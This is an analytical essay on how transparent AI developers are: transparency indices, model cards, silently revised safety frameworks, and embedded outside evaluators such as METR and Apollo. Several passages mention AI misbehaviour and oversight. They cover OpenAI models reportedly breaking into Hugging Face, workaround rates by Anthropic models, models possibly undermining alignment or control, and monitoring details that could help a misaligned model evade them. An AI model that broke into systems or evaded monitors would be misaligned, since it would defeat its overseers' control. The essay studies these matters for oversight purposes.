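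Some individual cases show the decline much more clearly than the averages do. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta described the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but not in Llama 4, for which it published no technical report. Part of Mistral's fall has a different cause, because anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one.

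In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) made a fairer comparison by keeping the questions fixed. They applied 24 of the Index's indicators, all related to the main stage of training, to 41 models with downloadable weights. They then made 24 comparisons between successive releases within ten model families. The later model scored lower in 11 comparisons, higher in six and the same in seven. Overall, the later models lost 38 points and gained 28. That net loss of ten points is small, since 576 scores could have changed (24 indicators in each of 24 comparisons).

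The total scores hid some losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from an unusually open model family, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 had gained three points and lost three others. Meta's report on the first Llama named its data sources and gave the share of each, but none of the later Llama reports in the sample has an equivalent breakdown. A lost point means only that the newer documents neither contain the information nor confirm that the older information still applies. The comparison excludes models whose weights are secret, such as Claude and GPT-6.

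Even the more open developers leave important gaps. None of the 41 models met the indicator on overlap between training and test data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

### What companies published when researchers asked

A change of method also explains much of the earlier rise, from 37 to 58. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for what companies had already published. For the next edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to report on each indicator themselves and published their answers. Each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs was scored on Jurassic-2 both times and went from 25 points to 75. OpenAI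 was also scored on the same model as in 2023, and gained one point.

These results suggest that companies leave out much that they are willing to publish. Some of the new answers were easy to give, such as a statement that the company had not used human labour to create training data. Others were more substantial, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Defenders of voluntary documentation can fairly say that companies disclosed this information in response to a public ranking and a direct question, without any law. Critics can reply that the companies had not thought it worth publishing until somebody asked.

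According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

The researchers scored six of the companies that had not written a report and left out the other ten they had approached. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined and was left out of the ranking rather than placed last. In the economic model of disclosure, silence hurts a company only if people notice it, and few people will notice that a company is missing from a table of 13.

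### Does the Index reward what is easy to score?

The Index scores each indicator as zero or one, so disclosing how much water a company used in training counts for as much as publishing its risk tests. IBM earned the point for risk testing with scores on a single test suite, covering categories such as deception and violence, while Anthropic earned the same point for much longer documentation. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples that the researchers had supplied. This may simply have made the answers clear, but it also fits Power's argument that organisations learn to produce what the assessor can count.

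The researchers have tried to limit this problem by making some questions stricter, and they publish every answer so readers can judge for themselves. They do not claim to measure safety. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon would learn more from Anthropic's system card than from IBM's score of 95.

Other sets of questions produce very different results. In a benchmark for German public authorities, *MÖVE* (2026) scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act, and they averaged 64%. Two small Llama models from Meta and two open models from OpenAI scored 74%, about twice what those companies' flagships got on the Index.

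Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored companies on how well they document changes to their models after release. AI21 Labs, which came third on the Index, got 34% of the points, while xAI got 41%. So a company can be open about how it built a model but say little about how the model changed later. The individual indicators are more useful than the totals because readers can pick the ones relevant to a particular decision.

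### Gaps in ordinary model cards

The Index covers only a few large companies, while developers of all sizes publish model cards on Hugging Face. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards and found that developers usually described how they had trained the model, but often left out its limitations, test results and environmental impact.

More recent studies have examined fewer cards in more detail. Puhlfürß and colleagues checked five cards that earlier studies had praised and five from the most popular models in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the data, the training or the results. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, compared with two of the popular ones. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time. Ten cards are too few to give reliable percentages, but the emphasis on training matches the larger study.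 Large automated counts may miss information because section names vary so widely. For example, a program that looks for a section called "Limitations" may not find the same content under another heading.

### Promises that change without notice

Developers also revise their documents, and readers may not find out what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens with safety frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with any changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that explained a revision. Zhu then traced 710 commitments, such as a promise to run a particular kind of test, across twelve pairs of successive versions.

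Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The companies had published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. They left 30% of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions out of their accounts and described another 34% only in general terms, for example by saying that some procedures had changed without saying which ones or how. Readers could therefore properly identify only the remaining 36%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

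Google DeepMind, for example, had set one of its thresholds at a substantial acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped that example and compared progress only with "historical rates". The announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In the next version it left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

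Excluding completely new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where companies had published an account of their changes, they failed to properly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

Of the two explanations Zhu considers, decoupling, the gap between paperwork and practice that Power also described, fits better with the fact that weakenings are harder to find. Decoupling need not be deliberate, since the staff who write changelogs may be proud of what they have added. The other explanation is that these staff may not know about every change their colleagues made, but that would not explain why weakenings are harder to find.

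The exact rates are uncertain. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and he had help from Anthropic's Claude models even though some of the frameworks were Anthropic's. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in general terms. The 30% figure, which counts only changes with no mention at all, is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure, which includes vague mentions. Counting whole sections instead of individual commitments lowers the rates to 20% and 49%. Nobody has made the same measurement for other industries, so it is hard to say whether these rates are unusual.

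The rates also exclude the five revisions for which Anthropic published a copy with every alteration marked. Zhu checked one of these and found all five material changes in the marked-up copy, but the written summaries did not identify two of them. Marked-up copies take little effort to produce and don't require the developer to judge which changes matter, although readers still have to work that out. Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and its account of that revision omitted 27 of the 86 material changes.

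### The model in the document and the model in use

A system card that is complete when a company publishes it can become inaccurate if the company later retrains the model, changes its hidden instructions or adjusts the filters around it. For example, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for its service from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. It recorded at least one of these upgrades in a changelog, but programs that used the name would have switched models automatically.

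Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models and tried to link each company's latest safety evaluation to the model customers were using. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, and all nine offered dated or numbered versions. But none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a customer's request was the one in the safety document. Only one researcher scored the companies, though a co-author checked the evidence, and they could not see changes inside the companies. Their study therefore shows that outsiders cannot verify the link, but not that companies often swap models in secret.

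This complicates the argument that outsiders can check a developer's claims by testing the released model. If their results differ from the system card's, they may be unable to tell whether the developer exaggerated or the model has changed.

### Models used inside the company

The Index scores companies on flagship models they have released, so it provides little information about models that only their staff use. These can matter more for safety than a public chatbot, because developers use them to write code, generate training data and test new models. A faulty or misaligned model with such access could damage later models before any customer saw them.

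Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what outsiders would need to know. They include models that are also on sale, as long as staff use them for sensitive work such as AI research. They want developers to disclose:

- how these models compare with the public ones, and what share of the company's computing power they use;
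- which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- which safeguards apply, and whether anyone has tried to defeat them;
- who has access, and which uses the company forbids.

Developers already publish some information about how they use their models internally. Anthropic wrote that its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of the model's development and reported being about four times as productive with it. OpenAI disclosed that researchers had used its Codex model to monitor and debug training runs. But these are isolated facts that each company chose to mention, so readers can't use them to compare companies or track one company over time. California's law and the EU's code of practice for AI developers both cover internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither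 specifies which details developers should disclose or make public.

Some published figures would be more useful if developers also gave totals. Anthropic, for example, reports a rate of less than 0.01% for workarounds and similar behaviour by Mythos 5.1, which would mean fewer than 100 cases in a million completions, or fewer than 100,000 in a billion. Readers would also want to know how many cases involved training a new model and how many involved routine office work.

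Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. If a company disclosed a sudden shift of computing power to internal work, rivals could infer that an important project had begun and might speed up their own. Details of monitoring could help a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They admit that companies would still have a reason to withhold facts that might make them look bad. Their paper does not measure how much of this information each developer leaves out.

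### Late, missing and very long reports

The timing of a report matters because customers begin to rely on a model as soon as it comes out. In 2025, four of the 13 companies in the Index both tested for risks before release and published the results by release day. Google was not one of the four. Anthropic published the cards for its 2026 models when the models came out, and published test results for Mythos Preview while that model was still unreleased.

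Length is easier to measure than completeness but much less informative. Anthropic's September card has more than 200 pages, yet the company earned no points on the 2025 Index for computing power or the make-up of its training data. A long document can also bury important facts, such as the hidden safeguards in Anthropic's June card.

Companies can write more while disclosing less. Wan and colleagues found that answers to the Index had grown longer over the years, partly because the researchers had asked for fuller ones, but also because companies had begun to explain why they would not answer. Anthropic's report repeated the same statement about proprietary information for 27 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33. An explicit refusal is better than silence because readers can see what is missing, but it adds length without answering the question.

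Zhu's results support the same point. Among the eight revisions with an account, companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unidentified (a correlation of −0.58). The correlation with the account's word count was much weaker (−0.24). Eight cases are too few for precise estimates, but a list would plausibly help more than a long essay about the reasons for a revision.

Even thorough reports may be hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that leading developers use differently defined measures of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, so a reader cannot tell which company's models are easiest to monitor just by comparing their scores.

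### Incomplete or selective?

Selective disclosure is worse than just leaving out a fact, because the company publishes true information that gives a better impression than the full record would. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou measured this in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), a study of environmental reporting by 4,750 companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007.

Their method takes the percentage of relevant environmental indicators that a company reports and subtracts the same percentage weighted by the damage each indicator represents. Suppose a company reports eight out of ten indicators, but the missing two account for 70% of its damage. It has reported 80% of the indicators but only 30% of the damage, so its selective disclosure score is 50 percentage points. If it had reported only those two indicators, it would score 20 − 70 = −50. It would look secretive on a simple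 count, even though it had disclosed most of its damage.

The study found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny and stronger pressure from global norms. This suggests that scrutiny can make it harder for the worst offenders to choose flattering facts, which is encouraging for people who want to scrutinise AI developers. But outsiders could often measure or estimate those companies' emissions. For AI, there is no agreed way to weight a missing weapons test against a missing figure for water use, so the same calculation is not yet possible.

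The Index therefore cannot distinguish selective disclosure from legitimate secrecy. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that outsiders think used the most. These companies may be hiding embarrassing figures or protecting a commercial advantage. Google cited commercial advantage, arguing that competitors could combine such figures with other details to work out its methods.

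Trade secrets cannot explain what Zhu found, because the companies had already published both versions of their frameworks. A rival could compare the two texts and learn everything a fuller changelog would have revealed. Such a changelog would only have saved other readers from making that comparison themselves, and they most needed help finding the changes that weakened a promise.

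## Whether independent evaluators make the documents trustworthy

Anyone can compare two published versions of a safety framework, as Zhu did, but comparing a published risk report with the fuller version that the company keeps requires inside access. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August report for revealing a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Ordinary readers cannot test that presumption, so people who think the value of documentation depends on independent checking want outside evaluators to test it for them.

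### Access, expertise and independence

An evaluator needs enough access to see what the developer left out, enough expertise to recognise a flaw, and enough independence to publish it. A simple calculation shows that having more of one does little to make up for lacking another.

Suppose that 30% of developers' claims about risk are misleading, and that an evaluator never objects to a sound claim. The evaluator finds a share *d* of the misleading claims and publishes a share *p* of what it finds. If a claim passes review without a published objection, the chance that it is misleading is

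0.3(1 − *dp*) / (1 − 0.3*dp*).

If an evaluator finds 80% of the misleading claims and publishes all of those findings, the chance that a claim it hasn't disputed is misleading falls from 30% to about 8%. If it finds just as many but publishes only a quarter of them, the chance falls only to about 26%, which barely justifies the evaluation. The result is the same if an evaluator publishes everything it finds but has such poor access that it finds only 20% of the misleading claims.

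Evaluators also need access early in a model's development. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and an outsider who sees only the model cannot assess those risks.

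Readers also need to know how thorough the evaluator was. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed that evaluators publish, along with their results, who carried out the work, what it covered, what methods and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the findings. Most of the existing evaluation reports examined in the paper left out important context of this kind, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

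Audit cards would reduce what Power called the obscurity of audit, because a reader could see, for example, that an evaluator had spent three days on a task that needed three months. But evaluators would write their own cards, just as developers write their own model cards, so readers could spot a thin review more easily than a dishonest one.

### Evidence before verification

Cotra finds AI companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify, so she thinks much of the talk about auditing those claims is premature. If an evaluator confirmed that a risk was "low", the public would have a second opinion but would know little more about the risk.

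Cotra wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses about a danger, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Under this principle of evidence transparency, readers still have to trust that the evaluator is not lying, but they should be able to examine the evidence and reach their own view on difficult scientific questions without relying on the evaluator's judgement.

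Independent evaluation would bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies and gain much less from faster progress. If evaluators only had to announce a verdict, a company could hire a friendly one and few people would notice. Publishing their methods and data would let outsiders check their work and make a weak investigation much easier to recognise.

As a METR employee, Cotra has an interest in a larger role for outside investigators, but the principle would also make METR's own mistakes easier to find. METR came fairly close to meeting it when it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra says a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as METR's staff can.

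Outside review can also catch errors in a company's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that argued Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

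METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. A reader who learned only that METR agreed would have missed the more useful finding, that Anthropic had supported a sound conclusion with a poor argument. METR published its original review next to an updated one that took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved.

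### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced the first such team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information instead, and share evidence and their conclusions with the public.

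Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic could veto publication when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed its misalignment argument. It cannot veto what METR publishes under the new arrangement, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

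A good evaluation requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests are harder to repeat when they rely on internal systems that only six outsiders can use.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-level access on 12 September. The company's first programme, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period.

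According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses after training to look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This limited review checks the company's tests more than its models, but those tests supply much of the evidence in a system card, so knowing whether they work could be very useful.

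In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research described a more ambitious project. Six of its staff would spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. They planned to find out whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it.

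Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he thought the four organisations were credible and their questions valuable. He also pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

A dispute over access broke out within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If Meinke is right, Apollo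 would see only part of one model's training, so it could hardly say whether models undermine control when OpenAI's staff use them.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but they know about the disagreement because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under. Without that right, OpenAI could have quietly narrowed Apollo's work and later reassured people by pointing out that Apollo had found no problem. So an evaluator's freedom to describe the limits on its work may matter as much as its freedom to publish its conclusions.

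### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One sentence in Anthropic's August risk report has provided the most revealing test so far of what outside review can add. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The financial news service Benzinga repeated the claim in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), along with Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company put into use.

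As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety framework counts progress as dramatically accelerated when two conditions hold. The company's models must be improving, or it must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from something else, such as more computing power.

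METR read the private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

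The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could not learn from it how close the estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic had serious doubts about which side it was on.

Readers of the public report could not tell whether the estimate behind "not yet by a factor of 2" was well below 2 or just under it. A company with an estimate of 1.3 and one with an estimate of 1.97 could both write that phrase. If each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 1% for the first company and 46% for the second. Anthropic's chance would be lower than 46%, because it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still high enough that the company called the possibility plausible.

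Commercial secrecy is a weak explanation for this wording. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the figures behind its estimate, but "roughly two, and possibly more" would have told a competitor hardly anything extra about its methods. A more innocent explanation is that an author with a threshold in mind naturally reports which side of it the estimate falls on. Anthropic also gave METR the version containing its doubts, so it was not hiding them from everyone. Whatever the motive, the public got a more confident statement than Anthropic's own analysis supported.

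METR concluded that the danger from the July models was low and that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR therefore did not overturn Anthropic's verdict on safety, but it did tell readers that the company might already have entered the stage at which it had promised to be more cautious.

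Other statements from the same week suggest something similar. In the registration document for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts, read METR's public findings and thought the company had already met it. A reader of the August report who didn't know about the private version would have had little reason to expect either statement so soon.

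The correction came too late to affect several decisions, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between the risk report in August and METR's review on 5 November. An evaluator who reads the private version of a report while the company is still drafting the public one could ask for better wording before anyone relies on it.

### METR's own estimate

METR also made its own estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method.

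METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

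The main published measurement uses a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly this score rose before and after October 2025. A factor of 1.9 means that a year at the recent pace produces as much improvement as 1.9 years at the earlier pace.

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
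| Benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark scores, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later increase, or the company's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

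Inside access changed the main figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding more recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. The internal models also made it much less likely that progress had jumped once and then returned to its usual pace, which someone could still argue from the released models alone.

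METR found it harder to say how much of the increase came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. One researcher said AI had made it possible to try many ideas that would once have taken a day or two each to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls on Slack, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments may fail.

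METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it from 1 to 1.8. This would fall short of a threshold that required AI to cause the whole doubling, but it would meet one that required a doubling caused mainly by AI. So people who accept all of METR's figures could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, depending on how they read the policy, and Anthropic, which wrote the policy, decides how to apply it.

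### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Readers can follow the benchmark analysis fairly well, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included METR's analysis of what might prevent AI research from accelerating further, which is an important part of any forecast.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety framework, gave a similar reason. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

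This is a better reason for secrecy than usual, because METR was studying how a company had sped up its research, and publishing the details might help competitors do the same. People who fear that AI is advancing too quickly have more reason than most to accept it. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping its methods secret, and readers cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary. METR reported the reason without endorsing it.

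METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than unmarked deletions because readers at least know which conclusions they cannot check. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

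By Cotra's standard, this was a serious shortfall. Even readers who trusted METR not to lie could want to check whether it had interpreted ambiguous evidence well, and the redactions prevented that. But heavy redaction is not inevitable. When METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, it stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in its report. That assessment concerned AI agents running without permission, and evidence about this is probably less useful to competitors than evidence on how to do research faster.

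### The objection to METR's independence

Before METR's findings appeared, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, and gave several reasons.

The most serious objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they evaluate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

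Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always intended for METR, but cannot prove it.

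The remaining complaints are that METR is small and has little power over Anthropic. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has about 35, few of whom evaluate models. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

METR's defenders have good answers to some of this. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. The RAND grant equals about a seventh of that amount, so losing it would hurt METR but probably not close it. METR used most of Anthropic's free tokens in the November assessment to analyse data, so they were more a working tool than a reward. They still save METR money, and it would be easy to publish their value.

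The complaint about staff numbers is strong if METR is supposed to supervise the whole company, but weaker when it investigates a single question, as it did for 11 weeks in the autumn. A small team can usefully estimate how fast research is moving, but that estimate doesn't show that anyone has checked the biology tests or computer security.

METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its finances are. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host probably would not have published either finding. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration, so they do not seem to have been trying to confirm what they already believed.

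However, the November finding is a weaker test of independence than it looks, because it may have helped Anthropic's business even though it was bad news about safety. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have welcomed the news that its models were improving twice as fast as before. METR's criticism in May had no such appeal, so it is a better test. A finding that could delay a profitable release would be better still, but none of METR's published disagreements with Anthropic has had that effect.

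Gyges's point about revocable access is the hardest to answer. METR has strong reason to protect an arrangement that gives it information nobody else outside the company can see, and it could soften its criticism without anyone intending to deceive. METR's right to report redactions offers some protection, as does the embarrassment Anthropic would suffer if it expelled an evaluator after a critical report. But neither gives METR anything like the legal powers of a bank supervisor, so Amodei promised too much with his comparison.

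Anthropic itself says that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's team depends on Anthropic operationally, since it works in the company's offices, on its equipment and with its permission. Some of this dependence is unavoidable if an outsider is to see what employees see. A more distant evaluator would miss a lot, but a close one has access that the company could withdraw.

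### Knowing which system the evaluator tested

Even an independent evaluator may be unable to prove to readers that it tested the right model. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital affairs minister, has pointed out that outsiders cannot confirm which system an evaluator tested. Abraham and Bucknall had the same difficulty matching published safety results to the models customers were using.

Embedded evaluators have a better chance of matching test results to the right model, because they can follow a model through the company's records. For example, METR placed unreleased models on a timeline using the dates when most of Anthropic's staff first got access to them. But METR took those models' test scores from Anthropic, so it still relied on the company to match each score to the right model. An evaluator that ran its own tests on the internal system would have firmer evidence, but readers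 would still have to trust its account of which system it had tested.

As a partial remedy, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, without revealing the weights themselves. The evaluator could confirm that the fingerprint matched the model it had tested. The fingerprint would not cover the filters and hidden instructions that customers encounter, so the evaluator would have to document those separately and recheck them after each update.

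### Who controls what

Outside evaluators take over some parts of the process much more than others. In the table, "commissioned review" means a limited piece of work that a developer arranges with an outsider, such as METR's ten days of testing for the Mythos 5.1 system card. OpenAI describes some of its outside testing similarly, as teams applying their own methods to a particular danger.

| | Self-report | Commissioned review | Embedded evaluation |
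|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | The developer chooses and runs them | The evaluator can use its own methods, within the time and access that the developer allows | The evaluator chooses its methods and sees internal records; the developer can limit the scope or refuse requests |
| **Thresholds** | The developer sets them | The developer sets them | The developer sets them; the evaluator can say publicly that a model has crossed one |
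| **Interpretation** | The developer decides what the results mean | The evaluator gives its view; the developer decides what to conclude in its own documents | The evaluator reaches its own conclusion from fuller evidence; the developer still makes its own decisions |
| **Publication** | The developer decides what to print and when | The terms vary; Anthropic could edit METR's summary in one case and veto a review in another | The evaluator publishes; Anthropic can require redactions, and OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

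Embedded evaluation changes interpretation and publication the most. METR could read Anthropic's private doubts, disagree with its verdict and tell the public, which no reader of a system card could have done. It changes thresholds the least, since evaluators can criticise a company's definition of danger but cannot replace it. Under all three arrangements, the developer still decides whether to release a model.

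Power predicted that checks of this kind would move trust from the organisation to its checker and leave the public wondering who checks the checker. His prediction fits the redacted half of METR's assessment well. Readers who cannot see the best evidence have to judge METR by its reputation, much as investors judge an accountancy firm. The summary of AP's (2026) story on the assessment shows how easily this happens, because it called METR "an independent monitoring group" and reported the finding of a doubled pace without the range of uncertainty.

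METR has earned some of that trust, however. It found a miscounted survey answer, reported a private estimate that made the public one look too confident, and told readers where they would have to take its word. It also published enough of its benchmark analysis for critics to dispute the assumptions. Even when readers cannot check the evidence themselves, they are better off relying on an evaluator with less to gain from a favourable verdict, though publishing the evidence would be a bigger improvement.

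Anthropic could publish the redacted material later. Its reason for the redactions will weaken as competitors catch up and its methods go out of date, which may take only a year or so in this industry. Publication would let outside scientists check whether METR had interpreted the evidence well and whether Anthropic had needed to withhold it.

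## Who can use the documents, and what changes as a result

Even if Anthropic published everything it redacted from METR's assessment, it would still have to meet the third condition of transparency, that readers can act on what they learn.

### Six kinds of reader

Readers of a system card have different decisions to make. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers enough subjects to offer something to each group of readers, but each also faces an obstacle to using it.

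| Reader | A decision the card could inform | Relevant sections | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Whether to let the model read email or browse the web | Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model | Competitors' cards may use different tests |
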